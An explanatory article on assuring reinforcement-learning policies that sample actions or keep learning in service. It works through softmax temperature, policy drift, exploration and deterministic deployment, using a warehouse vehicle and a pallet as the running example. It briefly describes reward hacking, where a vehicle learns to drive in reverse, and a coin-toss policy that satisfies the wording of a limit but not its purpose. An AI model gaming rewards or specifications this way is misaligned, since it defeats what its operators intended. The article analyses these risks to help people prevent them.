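# Assuring reinforcement-learning policies that sample their actions or keep learning in service

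## What does it mean to assure a learned policy?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. In supervised learning, every training example is labelled with the right answer, but a reinforcement learning program has to find out which actions improve its score, and an action may affect the score only many steps later. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers the method's use in small control problems, video games, drone networks and language models that reason. Assurance is the work of giving people who want to use such a system grounds for believing that it will behave acceptably.

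### States, actions and rewards

The usual description divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the present situation, and selects an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, count a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. On this reading, brake wear is a change in the environment, even though the brake is inside the vehicle.

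A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of this loop. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards and a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. If a vehicle's stopping distance depends on its load, for example, the state has to include the load. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Searching on a low battery sometimes runs the battery flat, and then someone has to rescue the robot. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

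The return is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards discounted. Training aims for a high expected return, which is an average over the possible random outcomes. This is a problem for safety because a bad event only lowers the return, so training can favor a policy that sometimes causes one. If cans are plentiful enough, the can-collecting robot gets the highest expected return by searching on a low battery and accepting an occasional rescue.

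A policy is a rule for choosing an action given the current state. In general, it is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A stochastic policy draws one action at random according to these probabilities. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for every state. A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment, from a start state to the end of the task.

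Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an agent in general gets only observations, from which it builds an internal state. It treats the assumption, common in textbooks, that the agent observes the whole state of the environment as a simplification. A vehicle whose camera cannot see behind a shelf may get the same readings whether or not a person is standing there, and its policy then cannot distinguish the two cases.

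During training, a learning algorithm runs the policy, records the rewards and adjusts the parameters many thousands of times. For physical machines, most of this happens in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Once the policy is in service, engineers can freeze its parameters or let the algorithm keep adjusting them using data from the policy's operation, which is called online learning. Ordinary product testing suits a frozen policy much better, because the policy in use is the same one the engineers tested.

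### Assurance, verification and validation

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary shared by ISO, IEC and IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim must name a property, set limits on its value and on the uncertainty about that value, and hold for a stated duration under stated conditions. "The vehicle is safe" does not meet this definition. "For the next year, on dry floors, the vehicle will hit an obstacle on fewer than one mission in ten" nearly does, but it still needs a limit on the uncertainty about that rate. The vocabulary does not cover the assurance of a service that its provider operates and manages on an ongoing basis, and a policy that keeps learning in service is close to that case.

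Assurance work is divided into verification and validation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes its definitions of both from the quality standard ISO 9000. *Verification* confirms, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. *Validation* confirms in the same way that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. *Verification (glossary)* and *Validation (glossary)*, in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, give shorter definitions. Verification confirms that the system was built right, and validation confirms that the right system was built. Researchers on neural networks often use "verification" more narrowly, for mathematical analysis of a trained network as opposed to test runs.

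A policy can pass verification and still fail validation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage the goods, and keep its probability of hitting an obstacle to 0.1 or less. Checking the trained policy against these figures is verification. Validation includes judging whether a business could accept a collision on one mission in ten and whether real obstacles are scattered as evenly as the simulated ones, which further tests against the same figures cannot establish.

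A high return also doesn't show whether the policy meets these requirements. The reward function in this example rewards the vehicle for getting closer to the goal and subtracts 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Nothing in that sum corresponds to "at most one in ten", so Imrie and colleagues measure the rates directly. They also warn of reward hacking, where the policy with the best score behaves in a way nobody wanted. For example, their vehicle might learn to drive every journey in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

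### What a test result covers

To test a policy, engineers run rollouts and count how many go wrong. The notation in *ReVar* (2022), a paper on estimating how well a policy performs, helps to pin down what such a count measures. A start state s₀ comes from a distribution d₀. At each step the policy draws an action from π, and the environment draws the next state from the transition probabilities P. The probability of any particular sequence of states and actions is then a product:

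d₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The policy π consists of the network's parameters and the rule that turns the network's output into an action. A test result applies directly only to a fixed combination of parameters, sampling rule, range of start states and environment. If any of these changes, the rollouts come from a different distribution, and the old result is at best indirect evidence about it. The validated version is the exact parameters and sampling settings on which the engineers gathered their evidence. Even with all four conditions fixed, the test result only estimates the underlying rate. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that true performance is a statistic over an infinite sample of runs, which nobody can carry out.

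The states a vehicle meets along the way need no separate place among the four, since they follow from the others, but they still matter a great deal. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy shapes the states it encounters, so small errors can compound. A policy may withstand small disturbances at every step and still reach an unsafe state.

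Evidence about a learned policy applies to one set of parameters and does not carry over to the training method that produced them. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same algorithm yield different policies. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this variation by taking ten policies trained with the same method but different random seeds and comparing the action probabilities of every pair on states that the ten policies reach. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) splits the variance of test scores into a part from differences between training runs and a part from the limited number of test episodes. With the customary ten runs and ten episodes, adding episodes did not reduce the variance by much, so most of it must have come from the runs. An average over ten runs is reasonable evidence about an algorithm but poor evidence about the one network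 that somebody installs in a vehicle.

Marzari and colleagues describe a navigation policy that can choose forward, left or right, with an obstacle directly ahead. Their safety requirement is that the network must score left or right higher than forward for all sensor readings within a small margin of error. Meeting this requirement rules out driving forward if the vehicle always takes the top-scoring action. If the vehicle instead draws its action at random from the outputs, it can still drive forward, even when forward has the lowest score.

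There are usually too many possible start states to try them all. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes a large sample of start states and treats the average over that sample as the truth. The policies ranked in largely the same order when checked on smaller samples. This helps when choosing between two policies, but it doesn't show how either would perform from starts outside the sampled range.

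The delivery vehicle shows the difficulty. A verification team, whose plan the developers could not see, tested it from 500 random starts. It appeared to meet all three requirements, with 60.8% of missions successful, an average of 15.51 time steps in unsafe zones and collisions on 5.4% of missions. The team then tested the same network in the same simulator, running 250 trials in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle failed both of those requirements. Collisions rose to 7.6%, which still met the third.

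However, luck could explain why the vehicle succeeded on only 144 of those 250 missions, six short of the 150 needed to pass. Luck is less likely to explain the rise in time spent in unsafe zones. Even the original pass on that requirement is open to question, because the requirement limits the time on each mission, while the test reports an average. An average of 15.51 could include individual missions well above 20.

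**Environment.** All of these trials took place in a simulator, and Imrie and colleagues leave tests on a physical robot to future work. Mathematical proofs also depend on how well the environment is modelled. According to Marzari and colleagues, most methods for verifying policies assume that the environment's behaviour is known or accurately approximated, while real systems face disturbances, inaccurate models and changing conditions. They consider it an open question whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the policy together with its environment, or a set of possible environments.

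### The vehicle and the pallet

An imaginary warehouse vehicle carries goods along the aisles under the control of a learned policy, and a pallet lies in its path. The state consists of the sensor readings for the pallet's distance and direction and the vehicle's own speed and load. The policy can take three actions. Braking stops the vehicle short of the pallet, steering takes it around through a clear gap, and continuing causes a collision. Each action has a certain outcome, so a collision is uncertain only because the choice of action is uncertain. Braking and steering are both acceptable, so a tester has no reason to insist on one of them. The policy is stochastic, and in this state it gives "continue" a small but nonzero probability.

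Suppose the vehicle met the pallet repeatedly in testing and never hit it. This shows only that no collision occurred in the tests with these parameters, this method of sampling actions, these approach positions and this warehouse. The operators want to conclude that the vehicle will not hit a pallet next month. That conclusion can be wrong for three reasons that originate in the vehicle's own software.

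The same policy may also sample a different action when nothing has changed. The pallet is in the same place, but this time the policy draws "continue". The test record is still accurate, but it was evidence of how often the policy takes an action, and somebody read it as a guarantee of what the policy would do at the next encounter.

If the vehicle learns online, a few weeks of rewards for quick deliveries will change its network's parameters. The same parameters serve every state, so an update that speeds up travel along empty aisles can also unintentionally change the probabilities of the vehicle's actions in front of a pallet. Policy drift is the growing difference between the running policy and the validated one. As it grows, the test record describes the running policy less accurately.

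The system may also try something untested on purpose. Exploration means taking actions other than the one currently estimated to be best, to learn their effects. A learner that never explores cannot discover that it has underrated an action. The vehicle might, for example, continue towards an obstacle for which it has always braked, because its data contain almost nothing about what happens when it doesn't brake. To someone in the aisle, this looks like an unlucky draw from a fixed policy. But exploration chooses actions because evidence about them is scarce, so it leads towards the cases that testing covered least. It also contributes to drift, because its results become data for the next update.

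Operators can switch off the random draw, freeze the parameters or forbid exploration, but this reduces performance or the ability to adapt. They cannot switch off changes in the environment around a frozen policy. A new kind of plastic wrap may reflect the vehicle's laser differently, or a freshly polished floor may lengthen the vehicle's stopping distance. The policy's parameters are still identical to those of the validated version, and it would still give the same probabilities for the same readings, so a check on the software will not reveal that the environment differs from the one in the tests. Someone has to monitor the sensor readings and the outcomes to detect the change.

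Those readings can mislead about the cause because the policy influences which states the vehicle meets. An update that makes the policy favor a narrow aisle will bring the vehicle closer to pallets, and at odder angles, than in any of the tests. Its sensor data will then shift as if someone had rearranged the warehouse, even though the warehouse hasn't changed.

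## Why can a policy choose different actions in the same state?

A stochastic policy's network only produces probabilities, and a separate step then draws the action from them. When the warehouse vehicle drives on towards a pallet like those it has always braked for, its network may therefore have computed exactly the same numbers as on every earlier occasion. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) calls a policy deterministic if it selects the same action every time it gets a particular observation. Identical-state variance is the spread of the actions that one fixed policy takes when it gets the same state repeatedly, and it is zero for a deterministic policy.

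### From network output to action

If the policy has a short list of actions, the network produces one number for each, known as a score or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T)

Here z_a is the score of action a, the sum runs over all available actions, and T is the temperature, a positive number that engineers choose. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. Any action with a finite score has a probability above zero.

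A random number generator then picks one action according to these probabilities. In the sample code in OpenAI's *Part 3*, a lesson on policy optimization, the network computes the logits, a software object converts them into probabilities, and one call returns the number of the chosen action. Freezing the network's parameters therefore does not remove this randomness, which arises after the network has produced its output.

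Suppose the vehicle's network gives scores of 5 for braking, 4 for steering and 0 for continuing. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 1, which add up to 204.0. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.727, 0.268 and 0.0049, so the vehicle drives into the pallet about once in 204 encounters. The probability of at least one collision in 1,000 encounters is 1 − (1 − 0.0049)^1000, or 99.3%.

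| Temperature | Brake | Steer | Continue | Chance of a collision in 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.359 | 0.049 | practically certain |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.0049 | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.00004 | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000000002 | 0.0002% |

A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores before they are exponentiated. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes "continue" about 120 times rarer but raises the share of encounters in which the vehicle brakes only from 73% to 88%. Somebody watching the vehicle's everyday behavior could easily miss a temperature change that alters the collision rate a hundredfold. The temperature is one of the sampling settings that belong to the validated version.

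The calculation assumes that the vehicle draws an action once per encounter, but real controllers often draw many times a second. If the vehicle drew ten times per encounter, with the same scores each time, and one "continue" was enough to cause a collision, the risk per encounter would be 4.8%. If it drew three times and hit the pallet only when all three draws were "continue", the risk would be about one in 8.5 million. An assessor therefore can't judge the risk from an action's probability without knowing how many such draws it takes to cause harm.

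A list of scores does not suit a steering angle or a motor torque, which can take infinitely many values. Dividing each control into ten steps is a poor way out, since a machine with five controls would then have 100,000 possible actions. Instead, the network usually outputs the mean μ(s) and the standard deviation σ(s) of a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, and the policy computes its action as

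a = μ(s) + σ(s) × ε

where ε is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution. Imagine that the vehicle chooses how much clearance to leave when it steers around a pallet. The mean is 0.50 metres, the standard deviation is 0.10 metres, and it scrapes the pallet if the clearance is below 0.20 metres. That limit is three standard deviations below the mean, so the vehicle scrapes the pallet on 0.135% of passes, and the chance of at least one scrape in 1,000 passes is 74%. With a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the chance over 1,000 passes drops to about one in a million. The standard deviation does the job here that temperature does in a softmax policy.

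A normal distribution has no limits, so in principle the policy could draw any clearance at all, even a negative one. Engineers often pass the drawn number u through the function tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. This changes the probabilities too, because it crowds many values of u together near the two ends. The correct log-probability of the final action is

log π(a|s) = log N(u; μ, σ²) − log(1 − tanh²(u))

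where N is the normal density. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* lists leaving out the last term as a common bug. For assurance, this bug would corrupt any log that records how probable each action was. The squeeze also keeps only impossible actions out, and a dangerous action inside the permitted range is as available as before.

A language model is a softmax policy with a very large set of actions. Its state is all the text so far, and each action is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the sampler draws one token and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text as the new state. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small amounts of randomness build up. If the most probable token has probability 0.99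 at each of 200 steps, the sampler draws it at every step in only 13% of runs. In the other runs, at least one token differs, and the model computes the probabilities of all later tokens from the changed text.

Testers also have a harder time determining how likely a language model is to do something harmful. They can read the probability of "continue" directly from the vehicle's softmax. But a language-model agent can delete the wrong folder with many different commands, each of which can follow many different stretches of reasoning, so the probability of the deletion is the sum of the probabilities of all these combinations.

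### Why training leaves the randomness in

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of training algorithms, rely on the draw. They adjust the network's parameters θ to increase the expected return J(θ), using this formula for the direction of steepest improvement:

∇J(θ) = E[ G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here G is the return of a run, and the sum covers the actions the policy took in it. The formula comes from taking the logarithm of a run's probability, which turns the product of the policy's and the environment's terms into a sum. The environment's terms then drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. The method therefore needs no model of the environment, as Quer and Ribera Borrell (2023) point out in *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning*.

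Policy-gradient training needs a variety of actions to compare. The update makes the actions in a run more probable if the run goes well and less probable if it goes badly. The policy's own randomness supplies the variety. For example, the method in OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explores by sampling from the policy it is training.

Training reduces the probability of a bad action less strongly as the action becomes rarer. For a single decision with a softmax policy at temperature 1, the gradient for the score of "continue" is π(continue) × (Q − V), where Q is the return from continuing and V is the policy's average return. Suppose continuing causes a collision, with a return of −10, while braking and steering each return +1. When all three actions are equally likely, the gradient is −2.44. Once the probability of "continue" has fallen to 0.0049, the gradient is −0.054, about 46 times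 weaker, even though the return from a collision is unchanged. The probability would reach zero only if the gap between the actions' scores became infinite, and training stops long before that.

Some methods also reward the randomness itself. Bista describes soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control, which adds a bonus for entropy to keep the policy exploratory and less brittle under uncertainty. Entropy is a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Such maximum-entropy methods aim for the highest value of

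E[ Σₜ (rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ))) ], with H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

where rₜ is the reward at step t and α sets how much the entropy H is worth compared with reward. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). This is the softmax formula again, with the actions' values as scores and α as the temperature.

If 5, 4 and 0 are the true values of the vehicle's three actions and α is 1, then the policy that hits a pallet once in 204 encounters is the best possible under this objective. Its expected value of 4.708 and entropy of 0.610 total 5.318, while always braking has a value of 5 and no entropy, for a total of 5. Even perfect training would not remove the collisions, because training brings the policy closer to this optimum.

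Designers have two remedies, and both seem to have little downside in this example. They can forbid the policy from continuing, which lowers the best total by only 0.005, to 5.313. Or they can make the reward reflect how bad a collision is. The values above make a collision only five points worse than braking, and lowering its value from 0 to −8.5 would cut its probability to one in a million. The second remedy depends on the network learning that value accurately from an event that becomes rarer during training.

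A policy can also be deterministic. Deterministic policy-gradient methods train a network that outputs a single action for each state, using a second network to estimate how the return would change if the action changed slightly. Engineers have to add random noise during training so that the algorithm explores, but they can remove it afterwards.

### When a random policy is the best one

The need to sample actions during training doesn't justify sampling them in service. If a policy can see the full state and only has to maximize its expected return, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every random one, a result that *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) starts from. The case for randomness in service depends on one of those conditions not holding.

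Hidden state is the best-studied case. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical to the agent and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while B earns −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, A and B swap roles. An agent that always chooses the same action earns R at most once and then −R at every later step, whereas an agent that chooses A or B with equal probability averages zero per step.

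With R = 1 and each step's payoff counting 0.9 times as much as the previous one, the best deterministic policy earns 1 − 9 = −8 and the coin-flip policy earns 0. Multiplying R by a thousand multiplies this gap by a thousand, which is how Singh and colleagues prove that a random policy can be better by any amount. But the coin-flip policy still earns much less than an agent that alternates between A and B, which earns at least 8 because it is right every time after one possible mistake at the start. An agent that could see the state would earn 10.

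Alternating requires the agent to remember which action it took last, and Singh and colleagues were studying policies without memory because these are easier to search for. So when state is hidden, randomness is useful mainly as a substitute for memory, and sometimes a poor one. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, give a three-state problem in which the agent observes nothing and does best by choosing one of its two actions with a probability of about 0.39. In another of their problems, a counter goes up by one after each right action and returns to 1 after a wrong one, and the agent sees only whether the counter is odd or even. The best random policy they found hardly beat the best deterministic one, which earned 4.02 out of a possible 10. Deterministic policies that repeat a fixed cycle of rules earned 7.48 with a cycle of three steps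 and 9.61 with a cycle of nine.

Even where randomness helps, a policy needs it only in certain states. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey with the same title as Bista's book, mentions an agent looking for a printer that any deterministic policy without memory would take infinitely many steps on average to find. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) includes a maze in which four positions look the same, but the agent should go left from two of them and right from the other two. The computed policy chooses each direction about half the time, because a fixed choice would leave the agent unable to reach the goal from some starting points. The policy does not randomize where the agent can identify its position, or where all the positions that look alike require the same move. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*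 proves more generally that the number of states that look alike limits how much randomness an optimal memoryless policy needs, whatever the rewards are. A pallet in plain view is not ambiguous in this sense, so hidden state cannot justify the vehicle's 0.0049.

A policy may also randomize to meet a limit on an average. Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a fast route, which earns 10 and spends 30 time steps in zones that could damage its load, or a slow route, which earns 6 and spends 10. If the average must not exceed 20 steps, a vehicle that always makes the same choice must take the slow route and earns 6. Choosing by coin toss earns 8 on average and meets the limit exactly, but half of the missions still spend 30 steps in the unsafe zones. If the requirement was meant to protect each load, as in the example from Imrie and colleagues, the coin toss satisfies the wording of the limit without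 providing that protection.

Finally, an opponent can exploit a predictable policy. Singh and colleagues note that this is again a form of hidden state, since a player does not know the other player's move. For example, suppose a security robot can guard only one of two doors, with goods worth 3 behind the first and goods worth 1 behind the second. A thief who knows the robot's policy takes 1 if it always guards the first door, and 3 if it always guards the second. If the robot guards the first door with probability 3/4, the thief can expect only 0.75 from either door. This works as long as the thief cannot predict the draw, so a tester who fixes the random number generator's seed to make tests repeatable must make sure that nobody fixes it in service.

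### Separating the draw from other causes

Operators usually notice only that the vehicle did two different things at what looked like the same pallet. The policy may have sampled different actions, or sensor noise may have slightly changed the laser readings. The policy may also have a memory that the operators did not think to check. Sinha and colleagues use the term "agent state" for whatever a policy keeps from its past observations and actions, such as the last few camera frames or the internal values of a recurrent network. A deterministic policy that depends on such a memory can respond differently to the same image. Even a step counter is enough memory for this, as in their policies that repeat a cycle.

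The law of total variance puts a number on each cause. Let A be a number that describes the action, such as the steering angle, or 1 for "continue" and 0 for anything else. Let S be the physical scene, M the policy's memory and O the sensor reading. Then

Var(A) = E[Var(A|S,M,O)] + E[Var(E[A|S,M,O] | S,M)] + E[Var(E[A|S,M] | S)] + Var(E[A|S])

The first term is the identical-state variance, averaged over all possible inputs to the network. The second comes from sensor noise, the third from differences in memory, and the fourth from real differences between the scenes. For a deterministic policy, the first term is zero, apart from any effect of tiny numerical differences between computations.

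Noise in the environment acts after the policy has chosen an action. Quer and Ribera Borrell write the next state as h(s, a, ξ), where ξ is a random disturbance such as a slippery patch of floor. An observer can separate this disturbance from the policy's own randomness only by recording the actions as well as the results. In an example from Gross and Spieker, the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain square with probability 0.2, so the agent arrives there 6% of the time. It would arrive equally often if the policy moved up 6% of the time and the move always led to that square.

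With such a record, the same law divides up the variance of a result Y from a fixed state s:

Var(Y|s) = E[Var(Y|s,A)] + Var(E[Y|s,A])

Suppose the vehicle brakes 73% of the time and otherwise steers. Braking delays it by 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and steering delays it by 4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The environment then contributes 1.8 to the variance of the delay, and the random choice of action contributes 7.1. Lowering the sampling temperature would therefore make this vehicle's journey times much more regular, while improving the floor would have little effect.

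*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies this division to tests of language models by collecting several answers to each question. One part of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the model giving different answers to the same question. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right has the same average score as one with a 50% chance on every question, and a single answer per question can't distinguish them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds a part for the wording of the prompt. When the temperature and the model are held fixed, the overall shift each causes is constant and adds nothing to the variance, although their interactions with particular items and prompts still contribute. Repeating the test at one temperature therefore can't show how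 another temperature would shift the results overall.

Variance can mislead when the action that matters is rare. Suppose the vehicle continues with probability 0.001 when its reading is clear and 0.04 when light glares off the plastic wrap, which happens in one encounter in ten. Overall, it continues with probability 0.0049. Glare makes a collision 40 times more likely, yet about 97% of the variance is identical-state variance, which suggests that the readings hardly matter. Testers therefore need the probability of the dangerous action in each kind of state as well as the variance.

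To measure identical-state variance, a tester saves one complete input to the policy, including its memory, and feeds it to the network repeatedly with a new random seed for each draw. Reusing the seed would produce the same action every time and make a stochastic policy look deterministic. Ten thousand draws from the vehicle's policy at temperature 1 should contain about 49 cases of "continue", give or take 7. The tester can calculate this expected count from the network's probabilities without sampling, so a sampled count that clearly differs from it suggests a fault in the sampling code or a changed temperature.

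The tester can then reintroduce the other causes one at a time. Resetting a simulator to the same scene but generating new sensor readings adds sensor noise, and starting from different histories adds the effect of memory. Carrying out the chosen action and recording what happens adds environmental noise. A tester can't return a real vehicle to exactly the same state, down to the dust on the lens and the charge in the battery, but the vehicle can record the inputs to its network. Replaying one of those recordings on a computer isolates the random draw of the action as well as a simulator does.

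## Does always taking the most probable action solve the problem?

Engineers can switch off sampling in a trained stochastic policy without retraining it, an approach called deterministic deployment. A softmax policy then takes the action with the highest score, and a Gaussian policy takes the mean. The warehouse vehicle would brake every time in the state where it used to drive on once in 204 encounters. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common practice, because controllers that act at random typically do not meet industrial standards for reliability, safety and traceability.

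The sampling settings are part of the validated version, and a model checker can find different failure probabilities with sampling on and off. Engineers therefore have to switch sampling off before they test. They also have to vary the tests more. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that always takes its top action in a video game without randomness would play the same game 100 times, so they started each of their 100 test games from a different position.

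### What switching off the noise costs

Montenegro and colleagues study policies whose action is μ(s) + ε, where μ(s) is the action the network computes and ε is zero-mean noise, drawn afresh at every step and independent of the state. The expected squared length of ε is at most dσ², where d is the number of action dimensions. They write J_A(θ) for the expected return of parameters θ with the noise and J_D(θ) for the expected return without it.

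Their main assumption is that small changes to the actions have a limited effect on the return. If two policies' actions at step t never differ by more than δₜ, their expected returns differ by at most the sum of Lₜδₜ over all steps, where the Lₜ are constants that depend on the task. With L as the sum of these constants, it follows that

|J_D(θ) − J_A(θ)| ≤ L√d σ

because the noise shifts each action by at most √d σ on average. Training, however, looks for the parameters θ_A* that work best with the noise on, and these may not be the best ones with it off. If J_D* is the return of the best deterministic policy, then

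J_D* − J_D(θ_A*) ≤ 2L√d σ

The factor of 2 arises because the noise can raise the trained policy's return by up to L√d σ and lower the best deterministic policy's return by the same amount. For a machine with four motors, L = 5 and σ = 0.1, the loss is at most 2 units of return. Halving the noise halves this limit, and quadrupling the number of motors doubles it.

Montenegro and colleagues also construct a problem where the loss is at least 0.28L√d σ, so a better proof could reduce the constant 2 but not remove the dependence on noise and dimension. In their construction, the reward falls twice as steeply on one side of the best action as on the other. In a vehicle example, the action could be the clearance the vehicle leaves when it passes a pallet. The best clearance earns a reward of 1, which drops by 2 per metre if the vehicle passes too close and by 1 per metre if it passes too wide.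 With uniform noise of standard deviation 0.10 metres, training shifts the mean 5.8 centimetres to the wide side, where errors reduce the reward less. When engineers switch the noise off, the vehicle still passes 5.8 centimetres too wide and earns 0.942.

That error happens to be on the safe side. If the reward penalized delay more steeply than closeness, the same effect would move the vehicle towards the pallet.

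These bounds apply to expected return, not to the collision rate. Collisions also tend to break the main assumption, because a slight difference in steering angle can turn a near miss into a crash. Even where the assumption holds, L can be very large, because it can grow with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. This factor is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The theorem also requires the same noise in every state, which excludes networks that output their own standard deviation. It has no counterpart for discrete choices, such as whether to brake or steer, because they have no mean action.

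Training with very little noise would keep the loss small but slow learning. In the analysis by Montenegro and colleagues, the number of rollouts needed to come within e of the best result grows roughly as 1/e³ if the noise is fixed. If engineers shrink the noise to come within e of the best deterministic policy, the number grows as 1/e⁵, even under favorable smoothness conditions. Halving e then takes 32 times as many rollouts instead of 8. In tests on three simulated robots with noise variances from 0.01 to 100, the gap between the noisy and noise-free returns widened as the noise grew. Yet the best deterministic policies came from training with an action-noise variance of 1 on one robot and 10 on the other two.

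### When the most probable action is the wrong one

Training can make an action more probable than each of the others even when that action is unsafe. Suppose a pallet carries transparent crates, which the vehicle's sensors barely detect, and the network gives "continue" a probability of 0.40, braking 0.35 and steering 0.25. A vehicle that samples its actions avoids this pallet 60% of the time, while one that always takes the most probable action hits it every time.

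Whether deterministic deployment reduces collisions overall depends on how common such states are. If a fraction q of encounters involves transparent crates and the rest are like the ordinary pallet, sampling causes a collision in a fraction 0.0049(1 − q) + 0.40q of encounters, and deterministic deployment in a fraction q. The two rates are equal when q is about 0.008, or about one encounter in 120. Deterministic deployment is safer if transparent crates are rarer than that and more dangerous if they are more common.

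Always taking the most probable action makes the fault easier to find. A single test with transparent crates reveals the collision, and an engineer who attributes it to chance can repeat the test. Mathematical verification is also simpler, because it needs only a proof about which action scores highest, as in the navigation example from Marzari and colleagues. But if nobody tests with transparent crates, the vehicle will hit every pallet of them it meets.

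Taking a language model's most probable token at each step does not always produce its most probable answer. Suppose an agent starts a command with "move" 60% of the time and "copy" 40% of the time. Three equally likely commands start with "move", so each has a probability of 0.2. Only one command starts with "copy", so it is the most probable, at 0.4. But taking the top token each time produces one of the move commands.

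Switching off sampling can also trap an agent in a loop when different states look alike. For example, a charging station might stand halfway along an aisle, between two spots that look the same to a vehicle's sensors. The vehicle should turn right at one spot and left at the other, so training leads it to choose each direction about half the time. With sampling off, the vehicle turns left at both. From one side it reaches the charger, but from the other it drives to the end wall, turns round, returns to the same spot and turns left again, until its battery is empty. With sampling on, it would need two attempts on average. If the two actions have exactly equal scores, the order in which they are listed in the code may determine which side fails. As in the earlier example from Singh and colleagues, giving the policy some memory is a better remedy than leaving it random.

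A policy that has to keep learning in service needs exploration to correct any underestimate of an action's value. Montenegro and colleagues note that learning without any random actions is possible only under strong assumptions about how regular the environment is. Operators can run a deterministic policy in the warehouse and let a sampling copy learn in a simulator, but the copy learns only about the simulator.

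### Eighty answers at temperature zero

Deterministic deployment also assumes that the same input always produces the same scores. This is often false for language models on shared servers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports generating 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The temperature was set to 0, the usual instruction to take the top token every time. The answers included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

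All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where they give Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Nearly all of the 80 versions must therefore have come from later splits.

Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to the huge number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time. It also found that the computation that produces a language model's scores normally contains no step that depends on which of the graphics processor's cores finishes first. These findings contradict a common explanation, that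 the cores finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results in that order.

The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies in size with the number of other people using the server at that moment. The processor runs small programs called kernels, which divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two cores to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core can take whole requests, and the sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results may differ in their last digits.

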